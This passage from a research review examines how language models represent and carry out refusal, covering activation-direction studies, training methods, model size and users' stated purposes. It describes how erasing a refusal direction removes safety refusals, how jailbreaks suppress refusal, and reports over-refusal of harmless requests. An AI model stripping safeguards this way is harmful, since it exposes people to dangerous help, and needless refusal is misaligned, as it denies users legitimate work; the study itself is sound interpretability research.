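Here μ is the average of the activations over a set of requests. Suppose each list of activations had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). Then *r* is (4, 0), so the two averages differ only in the first number.

Finding a direction shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations during a run and checking whether the reply changes. They can add the direction, which makes a harmless request resemble a harmful one, or erase it, which removes any differences that lie along it. Dong and colleagues used this kind of intervention to shift models' criterion on FlipAct.

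Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions usually have a similarity close to 0, so a value of 0.7 indicates a lot of overlap.

### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They did this at each layer and token position they considered, and kept the direction that affected refusal most effectively while changing little else.

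They then tested whether the direction was necessary for refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers erased the direction, the models refused far fewer, and a separate safety classifier rated many of their replies unsafe. To test whether the direction was sufficient for refusal, the researchers added it while the models processed 100 harmless requests, which the models then refused. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

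Scores on general tests of knowledge, science and mathematics hardly changed when the researchers removed the direction. Apart from Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, the models scored within the 99% confidence intervals of their original results. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, consistently fell. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects models refuse.

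Some of that fall came from the way they calculated the direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions that changed refusal without changing replies to harmless requests. Erasing the averaged direction lowered seven models' TruthfulQA scores by a mean of 5.6 points, while erasing the more selective one lowered them by 3.1. A drop in a capability score after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that refusal and the capability share a mechanism, because the intervention may also have removed something else. Some overlap may remain, though, because erasing the more selective direction still lowered scores.

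These results support the disposition view's premise that the models could have complied. They don't show that the models could have complied well, because the classifier checked whether a reply was unsafe, not whether its instructions would work.

### Separating harm from refusal

The averaged direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones. The direction may have made Gemma treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have made Gemma refuse and then give a stock reason.

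Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, resolved some of this ambiguity by studying mistakes, where the model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so harmfulness and refusal do not occur together. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, just before the reply begins.

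When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but its activations at the end of the formatting tokens resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The activations therefore seemed to reflect harm at the end of the instruction and whether the model would refuse at the end of the formatting tokens. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

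Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test to distinguish them. They asked models whether a request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model normally answers "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". In their example of a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No".

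This raises a doubt about what the refusal direction represents. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" is not refusing, since a model that refused would decline to answer the question. The research team accepted that the direction may work shallowly, by making words associated with refusal more likely. If so, it is closer to a verbal habit than to an inclination to withhold help, though the two would usually have the same result in ordinary conversations.

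The harm test has had mixed results elsewhere. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of judgements in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter repeat that also compared the effect with that of random directions. Only the Qwen result supports Zhao and colleagues' interpretation.

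Some jailbreaks seem to stop a model from refusing a request even though it still recognises the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues report that certain jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model's activations still represented the request as harmful. Their detector, Latent Guard, classifies requests using a model's own activations. The version for Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content. Qwen2 therefore had usable information about harm in many cases where it complied.

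### The same harm in several languages

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) offers another way to separate recognition from refusal, using a model that handles English and several Indic languages. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's language from the layer 1 activations with 99.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 40% by layer 11 (guessing would give 17%) and rose back to 96% by layer 18. The middle layers apparently represent a request's meaning with much less trace of its language, and the signal for harm is strongest there, at layer 9.

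The change in activations that accompanies refusal is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer. It also comes later, growing in magnitude from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. This would explain how a model can detect harm in every language but refuse more consistently in some. A low refusal rate in Hindi could come from a problem in the later layers, though a tester might take it as a sign that the model hadn't understood the threat.

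Recognition wasn't equally good in every language, though. The harm signal was 37.4 in English and between 22 and 25 in the Indic languages. Even at its peak, the separation between harmful and harmless requests was a modest 0.95 standard deviations. Reblitz-Richardson reports a separation of 5.01 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Both separations are a kind of internal d', but they come from different requests and different ways of reading activations, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-OSS is five times better at recognising harm.

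Other researchers have treated the separation as a weakness to fix. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that a model is more likely to refuse when it recognises harm.

### What remains after refusal disappears

If refusal depends on a model's moral knowledge, removing the refusal direction should damage that knowledge. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in three instruction-trained models. The tests included held-out harmful requests, to measure refusal, and 48 scenarios in which the model had to choose a moral judgement.

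| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after | Moral judgement before | Moral judgement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60.4% |

Removing the refusal direction eliminated refusal in OLMo and Qwen, and moral judgement stayed within the range that random interventions produced. In Llama, slightly more than half of refusals survived and moral judgement got clearly worse. Removing random directions of the same size left Llama's accuracy at about 74.7%, so the damage was specific to the refusal direction. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction at half strength, moral judgement fell by 8.3 points while refusal was still at 90%.

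A classifier could still identify moral content from the activations with 100% accuracy in all three models. This does not show that moral knowledge survived undamaged, because the test was too easy to reveal partial damage. The same kind of classifier scored 100% at every stage of OLMo's training that Reblitz-Richardson checked. It also did not detect the loss that appeared in Llama's judgements. Information can remain in the activations without the model being able to use it properly.

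Reblitz-Richardson tested which information OLMo's refusal decision uses by swapping parts of the model's activations between matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. If swapping a part changes the internal refusal signal, refusal depends on what that part contains.

Swapping 1, 3, 8 and 16 of the directions associated with moral content reproduced 5%, 46%, 59% and 66% of the effect of a full swap on the moral judgement signal. The same swaps reproduced 3%, 27%, 22% and 24% of the effect on refusal. Swapping a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, more than any of these swaps. OLMo's refusal therefore seems to depend on a fairly narrow signal of harm and only a little on the model's wider moral knowledge.

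The study used only 42 pairs for the refusal figures. In a related comparison, the difference between the effects on judgement and refusal was 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7 to 39. In a separate test of harmful intent, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most serious requests, so it may be unusually poor at refusing. A narrow signal could be one reason for that.

Llama again behaved differently. Swapping moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgement, so the two decisions seem to use much the same information. This is consistent with the damage shown in the table, because removing a refusal signal that carries moral content would also remove some of that content. The result for Qwen was inconclusive. Across these models, refusal ranges from largely separate from the model's knowledge to quite closely connected with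 it.

### More than one way to refuse

Passing the tests for necessity and sufficiency doesn't show that a direction is the only one that matters. Suppose a model refuses whenever two internal signals add up to more than 1.5. A harmful request produces 1 of each signal, and a harmless request produces none. Erasing either signal leaves a total of 1, so the model complies with the harmful request and that signal passes the test for necessity. Adding 2 to either signal makes the model refuse a harmless request, so that signal also passes the test for sufficiency.

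Wollschläger and colleagues found many such directions in real models. They found cones, which are regions of activation space where every direction can both trigger and prevent refusal, and separate directions that passed a strict test of independence. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other because later layers may combine them, so the researchers required that intervening on one leave the other undisturbed throughout the network. A low cosine similarity, such as the 0.1 between harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2, isn't enough to establish this kind of independence.

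Arditi and colleagues' results hint at the same complexity. After they removed the refusal direction, Llama 2 models without their default system prompt gave harmful answers to between 61% and 80% of a set of HarmBench requests. With that prompt, which includes safety guidelines, the range was 4% to 23%. A system prompt made little difference to Qwen models. Instructions can apparently make Llama 2 refuse in a way that doesn't depend entirely on the removed direction.

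The result can also depend on how researchers erase a direction. When Reblitz-Richardson tried a more limited intervention on OLMo's refusal direction, refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100 harmful requests. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. Intervening on random directions changed none of these decisions, so the refusal direction does affect refusal, but it doesn't simply turn it on or off.

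Different kinds of refusal may have their own directions. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared Gemma-2-9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals of questions about itself, such as what its system prompt says. The directions for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.252. Suppressing features linked to harm reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left the other kind at 100%. Suppressing features linked to self-reference reduced refusals of questions about the model to 35% and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%.

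The drop to 35% overstates how much more the model disclosed. Many outright refusals became evasive answers, and the share of replies that were neither refusals nor evasions rose only from 0% to 10%. The percentages are also rough, because the study used just 10 prompts of each kind to find the directions and 10 to 20 to test them.

When Khindkar and Povarova added the harm direction to questions about the system prompt, Gemma still refused, but it began to talk about danger and illegality. Such words rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 when they added random directions. The reason a model gives for refusing can therefore change even when the request and the decision stay the same. This is a problem for tests that use the stated reason to work out why a model refused.

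### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, which gives them more opportunities to decide whether to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) studied four open models of this kind, generating five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts and five replies from each chain. Replies from the same chain agreed much more often than replies from different chains, so the reasoning influences whether the model refuses.

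In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of the reasoning sometimes determined whether the model would comply. On one request about identity theft, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both openings mentioned the crime, so a failure to notice the subject can't explain the difference. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome emerged more gradually during the reasoning.

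Erasing a refusal direction reduced refusals in all four models. GPT-OSS's refusal rate on test requests fell from 93.4% to 3.5% or 7.0%, depending on where in the text the researchers measured the direction. However, on 24 prompts that every model had always refused, GPT-OSS's average compliance score reached only 0.52 or 0.56. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the method as less reliable for these models than for chat models that answer immediately.

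Reblitz-Richardson got a different result for GPT-OSS. Two candidate directions reversed 4% and 0% of its refusals, and a third removed 88% of them only by making the model incoherent. The studies differed in which requests they used, how they intervened and how they treated broken replies, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Until someone runs both methods on the same requests, it is unclear whether GPT-OSS has a single direction that controls refusal.

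The intervention also reduced performance more in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested them on AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and BBEH (a collection of hard reasoning problems). Scores fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value, so a model that had scored 50% would typically drop to between 35% and 47.5%.

The researchers favour the explanation that refusal and reasoning are partly entangled in these models. Deciding whether to refuse may use some of the same machinery as solving a problem, which would make refusal more like a skill. But they calculated the direction for these tests by averaging over whole chains of reasoning. Chains that end in refusal probably differ from others in style and length, and erasing those differences could disrupt reasoning in general. Some altered models also got stuck in loops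 or failed to finish. Repeating the three tests after erasing random directions of the same size would help to distinguish entanglement from general damage.

### Declining from ignorance and declining from harm

Models also decline questions because they don't know the answer. If the same mechanism produces both these refusals and refusals of harmful requests, that mechanism can't be harm recognition.

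Son and colleagues used the matched requests described earlier to calculate one direction for each of the two kinds of refusal. Each refused request had a near-identical partner that the model answered, so subtracting the partners removed most of the effect of topic and wording. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the answerable questions, though the effect was much weaker in Gemma than in Llama.

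They also report that between 0.92 and 0.95 of each direction lies along a common direction, with a remainder of 0.32 to 0.39. These numbers follow from the cosine similarity and add no new information. If two directions of length 1 have similarity *s*, the component of each along the line midway between them is √((1 + *s*)/2), which is 0.92 for *s* = 0.70 and 0.95 for *s* = 0.79.

Other evidence shows that the overlap is lopsided. Son and colleagues trained a classifier to separate refused from answerable requests using only the safety examples, and it was right 80% to 86% of the time on the knowledge examples. A classifier trained on the knowledge examples was right only 58% to 63% of the time on the safety examples, where guessing would give 50%.

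Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more heavily on a general refusal signal. A simpler possibility is that the knowledge classifier learned to detect fictional people and things. Many of the unanswerable questions concern these, so detecting them would identify those questions well but wouldn't help with harmful requests. The knowledge classifier was unusually accurate on its own kind of question, at about 95%, as we would expect if it had learned this.

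In the last few layers, the two kinds of refusal diverged. The direction they shared made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely. The difference between them linked safety refusals to words about law and privacy, and knowledge refusals to words about what information is available. Son and colleagues describe this as the model committing to refusing and then specifying the grounds.

The description of the final layers seems right, and it resembles Khindkar and Povarova's finding that a direction can change the wording of a refusal without changing the decision. It is less clear that the model commits before it has any information about the grounds, because the classifiers already behaved differently in the early layers, so some information about the kind of request was available there. A model could recognise harm and ignorance separately, feed both into a common tendency to decline,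 and only then produce the matching wording. This would fit the compound view, because one tendency would serve two different skills.

### What separability implies

In several of these models, changing the harmfulness direction can change both the model's judgement of a request and its refusal, while changing the refusal direction tends to affect only the refusal. This is what one would expect if recognition feeds into an inclination to decline. For these models, it makes one objection to the compound view look much weaker, namely that training might produce a single function from requests to refusals, with no internal part for either recognition or inclination.

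The experiments don't show that refusal is only a disposition. They mostly remove the connection between recognising harm and declining, and provide little evidence about how hard it was for the model to learn to recognise harm. Stable scores on general mathematics and science tests don't add much evidence, because those tests don't require a model to judge whether a request is harmful. The scores closest to that skill, on TruthfulQA and on moral judgement in Llama, were among those that fell.

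The experiments also include an extreme case, where d' is low because the models recognise harm but no longer refuse. After the intervention, OLMo and Qwen refused none of the harmful requests, although they could still make moral judgements about as well as before. If they also refused none of the harmless requests, their d' would be about 0.

These studies don't establish how the leading proprietary models work. The largest model they tested has 72 billion parameters, and most have 20 billion or fewer. Outside researchers normally can't repeat the tests on closed models because they can't examine the activations. A more important difference than size may be that today's strongest models generally reason before they answer. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS with methods related to those it used for its proprietary reasoning models, so GPT-OSS is probably a better guide to such models than Llama 2 is.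 But the evidence for a single refusal direction conflicts most on GPT-OSS.

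## What training, size and stated purpose do to refusal

Developers change how models refuse by training them on different data, making them larger or having them reason before they answer. Users can change it by saying why they want something. The evidence doesn't fit well with refusal being purely a skill, which should improve whenever a model becomes more competent. Larger models don't reliably refuse better, and one sentence about the user's purpose can roughly triple some models' refusals. Training can change both how readily a model refuses and how well it picks out what to refuse.

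### Safety data in pretraining

Developers mostly teach refusal after pretraining, but they can start earlier. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens each. They added safety data from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Before that point, each version was trained only on safe text.

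For the safety data, Sam and colleagues used passages rewritten to keep the facts but explain the danger, and turned the most harmful passages into requests followed by refusals. In some versions they also inserted a warning tag into harmful text. SafeBeam, a modified way of generating text, uses this tag. It writes several continuations in parallel and drops those where the model gives the tag a high probability.

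With ordinary sampling, the versions that started getting safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining produced the fewest harmful completions, and the version that never got it produced the most. Starting partway through also worked best after instruction tuning, even though every version received the same refusal examples during tuning. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best.

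General ability barely changed. Average scores on seven standard tests were 37.2%, 36.7%, 35.6% and 36.1%, in order from the earliest start to none. However, such a small model had little ability to lose: it solved at most 7.4% of the school mathematics problems and scored close to guessing on a five-option common-sense test. Earlier starts also slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests, but those requests were ordinary instructions, not ones chosen to look dangerous.

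The most informative result is that a simple classifier could best separate safe from harmful text using the activations of versions trained on tagged safety data from the start. With ordinary sampling, however, these versions were not the safest. They were the safest with SafeBeam, presumably because it uses the tag's probability directly and doesn't depend on the model's own inclination to avoid harm. The compound view would predict this pattern, although versions that started on safety data earlier were also trained on more of it in total.

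The version trained only on safe text might have done poorly because a model has to learn about harm before it can avoid it, which would favour the skill view. But that version also saw no refusals during pretraining, which could explain the result about equally well.

### Moving the line within one topic

A company may want a civics tutor to answer questions about an election but refuse to write propaganda about it. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-8B this distinction using its own answers. They instructed the model to refuse about 40,000 manipulative political requests and used a classifier to confirm which answers were refusals. The model failed to refuse about 20% of the requests after a single attempt, but repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2%. They then trained the model on the confirmed refusals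 so that it would give such answers without the instruction.

Training on these refusals raised the refusal rate on manipulative political requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. It also cut unsafe answers on three general safety tests from 26.3% to 0.14%, although the training data covered only politics. But refusals of XSTest's safe questions rose from 2% to 74%. Learning only to spot political manipulation would not explain that increase, so the training seems to have made Qwen much stricter in general.

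López-Ávila and colleagues also tried adding examples of the model answering harmless political questions close to the line. They tested the effect on 1,539 pairs of requests. In one pair, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks for a text condemning its enforcement of the policy as malicious. They repeated the comparison on a DeepSeek model with a somewhat different training mix. Their refusal rates give these values of d' and c:

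| Model | Harmless examples near the line | Refuses harmful side | Refuses harmless side | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 91.9% | 32.9% | 1.84 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 87.7% | 4.2% | 2.89 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 85.3% | 82.0% | 0.13 | −0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 81.0% | 28.7% | 1.44 | −0.16 |

Without the extra examples, the DeepSeek model refused harmful and harmless requests almost equally often. With the examples, both models refused less readily and distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones much better. Training on correct answers had similar effects in Dong and colleagues' experiments on deciding whether to act.

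Both models could probably already tell a factual question from propaganda, and the examples probably taught them which of the two the developer wanted them to refuse. The improvement was also limited. When López-Ávila and colleagues made the same change to a different Qwen training mix, over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13.2%, and in the DeepSeek model it rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%. They didn't test general ability, so we can't tell from the study whether competence changed as well.

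Strictness also depended on which model wrote the training answers. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced another model's answers to harmless requests with Qwen's own, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. The requests were nearly identical in both cases, so Qwen can't have learned much more about which requests are harmless. However, a classifier had also checked that Qwen's own answers weren't refusals, so the change of model may not explain the whole drop.

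### Judging the answer instead of the request

These experiments assume that a model should either refuse a request or answer it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this is a poor way to train a model. They gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same details about remotely igniting a pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering problem but refused the one that began by asking how to light a pyrogen at a distance.

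OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently, using a method called safe-completion training. It rewards a model according to the safety of its answer, not according to whether it correctly refused. One grader scores how well the answer follows the safety policy (*s*) and another scores its helpfulness (*h*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a user asks for something that the model can safely explain only in outline. With invented scores, the options might compare like this:

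| Answer | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with a minor violation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Safe outline with alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward. A model also gains helpfulness points for explaining a refusal well and suggesting alternatives, so it can still get a good reward when it can't safely do any of what the user asked.

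To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer than the other on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. It was also more helpful when its answers were safe, and its failures were less severe.

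The two versions started from the same pretrained model, so greater general ability doesn't explain the improvement. But safe completion probably demands more skill than refusal. Under OpenAI's policy, the model must judge whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. It may give a broad overview of car thieves' methods, for example, but not detailed guidance, so it has to know which details would help a thief. Yuan and colleagues think the older policy of refusing outright was appropriate for early models such as GPT-4 but is too blunt for newer ones that can reason.

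This also makes a refusal rate harder to interpret. When GPT-5 received the engineering version of the pyrogen request, it apologised and declined to give figures, but it offered a checklist of questions for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. Whether this counts as a refusal depends on the judge. A model whose refusal rate falls after safe-completion training may be giving more dangerous help, or it may be withholding the same details as before and adding harmless help. The same problem affects d', because Gupta and Tanwisuth's method counts safe help with a harmful request as a failure to refuse.

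Some researchers want to keep a clear line between refusing and answering. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that preserves this line but makes the refusals more explanatory and constructive. OpenAI's policy also keeps outright refusal for some cases, such as when a user says they want to blow up a building. The model should then decline to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. A refusal rate is still meaningful for requests like that.

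### Larger models

General ability is a poor guide to refusal when researchers compare models from many developers. Comparing different sizes within one family removes some of the differences in training. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, sent 1,128 harmful requests to 19 reasoning models, including eight from the Qwen3 family:

| Qwen3 model, by parameters | Explicit refusals | Intention awareness | Practicality of answers |
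|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.8% | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 4.6% | 60.8 | 31.2 |
| 4 billion | 46.1% | 85.5 | 26.7 |
| 8 billion | 29.8% | 90.3 | 20.9 |
| 14 billion | 40.5% | 91.3 | 24.6 |
| 30 billion | 70.5% | 92.9 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 53.8% | 87.6 | 14.4 |
| 235 billion | 20.4% | 71.1 | 51.0 |

Intention awareness is meant to measure whether the model's reasoning addresses the user's intent before shifting to a safer response. Practicality measures how easily someone could carry out what the answer describes, so lower is better.

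Refusals generally increased with model size up to about 30 billion parameters, but the largest model refused less often than the 4-billion-parameter model. Gao and colleagues attribute this to an "always-help" tendency, in which the model treats malicious requests as if they had legitimate premises. That explanation is possible, but the evidence comes mainly from one very large model, whose training may have differed in other ways. Gao and colleagues also didn't test harmless requests, so the increase in refusals among smaller models could reflect strictness, skill or both.

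Models with higher intention awareness don't always refuse more often, even among the smaller models. The 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on awareness than the 4-billion-parameter model but refused much less often. Across all 19 models, Gao and colleagues found that answers to cybersecurity and privacy requests were the most practical for an attacker, even though the models often recognised an attack.

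Size mattered even less in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models on 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters completely refused 63% of them, while Llama 3.3 with 70 billion refused 32% and OLMo with 7 billion refused 21%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that refusal depends more on developers' safety methods than on capability. That seems right for these prompts, but testing seven models from different families can't rule out an effect of size. People also disagree about whether models should refuse political questions, so developers' policies probably matter more here than for requests about bomb-making.

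### Planning ability and safety intention

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) also separated competence from caution, in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. They asked 23 models to write plans for robots. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal, but a safe plan puts it in a drawer. The model is told where the child is, but not that the table is dangerous. The study tests safe planning rather than refusal, because every task has a safe solution and a model that declined would fail.

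Zhang and colleagues reported three main measures:

- Feasibility (*F*) is the share of plans that achieve the goal.
- The safety rate (*S*) is the share that achieve the goal without causing danger.
- Safety intention (*SI*) is the share that avoid danger, whether or not the plan would work.

To calculate safety intention, a program simulates each plan and fixes any step that couldn't otherwise happen, so that even a broken plan runs to the end. The three measures are roughly related by

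*S* ≈ *F* × *SI*.

The largest Llama model, for example, had a feasibility of 52.5% and a safety intention of 52.0%, which predicts a safety rate of about 27%. If it learned to plan perfectly without becoming any more cautious, its safety rate would nearly double, to 52%.

Larger models produced more safe plans mainly because more of their plans worked. Across 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, feasibility ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while safety intention stayed between 38% and 57%. With each tenfold increase in size, feasibility rose by an average of 26.8 percentage points and safety intention by only 4.5. The ratio of the second gain to the first is 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.34.

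The formula fits the data very closely (R² = 0.99), partly because of how the safety rate is defined. By definition, the safety rate equals feasibility multiplied by the share of working plans that are safe. The formula adds only the claim that this share is close to safety intention. When almost every plan works, the share and safety intention must be close, and when almost none do, both sides of the formula are near zero. The fit is looser in between. For eight of ten models with middling feasibility, only 31% to 41% of working plans were safe, although no model in the study had a safety intention below about 38%.

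Incompetence may also inflate the safety intention of small models. The simulation skips actions that don't exist, so a nonsensical plan causes no danger. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a safety intention of 41.4%, though only 0.5% of its plans worked. If some of that 41.4% came from garbled plans, caution grows faster with size than the slope suggests. The problem may be small, because when Zhang and colleagues checked 50 plans by hand, their judgements of whether the model had tried to avoid the danger always matched the automatic label.

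Safety intention measures more than inclination. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant actions to the task descriptions, GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly, but its safety intention fell by 24.4 points. The extra actions shouldn't make a model less inclined to protect a child, but they could easily make it overlook the danger. The slow growth of safety intention may therefore reflect limited recognition of danger as much as a weak inclination to avoid it.

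### Reasoning over a written policy

If refusing well is largely a matter of applying a policy correctly, a model that reasons through the policy should refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. A model that only became stricter would refuse more of both.

OpenAI trained o3 to reason this way using deliberative alignment. Developers add the relevant safety policy to a prompt and record the reasoning and answer a model produces using it. They then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model on the recorded reasoning and answer, so it learns to recall the rules. Safe-completion training builds on this method. In Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison, both versions were reasoning models, so the benefits of safe completion don't show what reasoning adds.

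The pyrogen example suggests that a model can apply a policy carefully only if it first recognises the possible harm that makes the policy relevant. In the published excerpts of o3's reasoning, the model cites the weapons policy when it refuses the blunter request, but it treats the engineering version as a technical calculation and doesn't mention the policy.

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, which allows a cleaner comparison. Gao and colleagues found that reasoning made the smallest and largest models' answers riskier, but made mid-sized models safer and more likely to refuse. Since all the requests were harmful, the mid-sized models may simply have become stricter.

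Results for robot planning were also mixed. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp gained 47.8 points in feasibility but only about 10 in safety intention, while two Qwen3 models produced fewer working plans and fewer safe ones. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which all reason before answering, scored 71% to 81% on safety intention, well above the open reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that high safety intention requires both reasoning and some undisclosed feature of the companies' training.

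None of these studies tested a model on both harmful and harmless requests, with and without a policy to reason over, so they leave the skill view's clearest prediction untested.

### What the user says the request is for

A user's stated purpose can change a model's response without any change to the model's training or size. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied how AI models treat one another. In one test, a user asked a model to build an experiment that would give another model impossible tasks and collect the most severe signs of distress. The user either gave no further reason, said the experiment might inform future research, or said it wasn't for research and they were just curious.

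| Model | No further reason | Might inform research | Not for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% | 15% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 18% | 55% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 0% | 4% |

These percentages include both outright refusals and cases in which the model removed the harmful core of the experiment and told the user. Cassel and colleagues note that Claude tended to assume the user was doing research unless told otherwise, which would explain why its first two percentages are so similar.

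Claude's abilities were the same in every condition, so the jump to 51% can't reflect a gain in competence, though it could reflect a competence Claude already had. If AI models can suffer, the experiment would be equally unpleasant for its subject whatever the user's motive, but research might provide a benefit that justifies it. On this reading, Claude weighed the benefit against the possible harm and judged that curiosity wasn't a good enough reason.

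Whether the change counts as better discrimination or greater strictness depends on what the tester thinks Claude should do. If Claude should refuse the request made out of curiosity and accept the one that might inform research, its refusal rates of 51% and 15% give a d' of about 1.1, which indicates some skill at telling the two apart. If the purpose shouldn't matter, the same rates show only that Claude became stricter, as models often do under a new system prompt.

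Claude's behaviour elsewhere somewhat supports the idea that it was using judgement rather than merely reacting to the words "not for research". It never refused to build a similar experiment when the user presented it as a way to measure emotional instability in language models. It was also more likely to refuse or add protections when the experiment's subject was a larger model, apparently because it thought larger models were more likely to have morally significant experiences.

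Claude's disposition still determined what it did with its judgement. GPT-5.5 almost never refused to build the distress experiment. In another test, the user asked for an experiment that lied to a model about a charity donation. GPT-5.5 declined to build it 87% of the time and usually built an honest version instead, while Claude declined only 11% of the time. Both models could raise objections, but they objected to different things.

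Judgement and a conditional disposition are therefore compatible. A model that consistently weighs a user's purpose will tend to refuse when the purpose is poor. It is still unclear how broad a range of evidence about purpose affects that tendency, and Cassel and colleagues didn't test how the models would respond to further justification or discussion. To test this, researchers could express the same idle curiosity in many ways, or add an obviously false claim that the request is for research. If Claude is judging the purpose, the wording should make little difference and the false claim shouldn't make it more likely to comply.

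## What a refused question does to a capability score

Most capability tests give no credit for a refusal, so anything that changes how often a model refuses can also change how capable it looks. Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the questions on a test and gets a share *a* of the others right. If the tester marks refusals as wrong, then

score = (1 − *r*) · *a*

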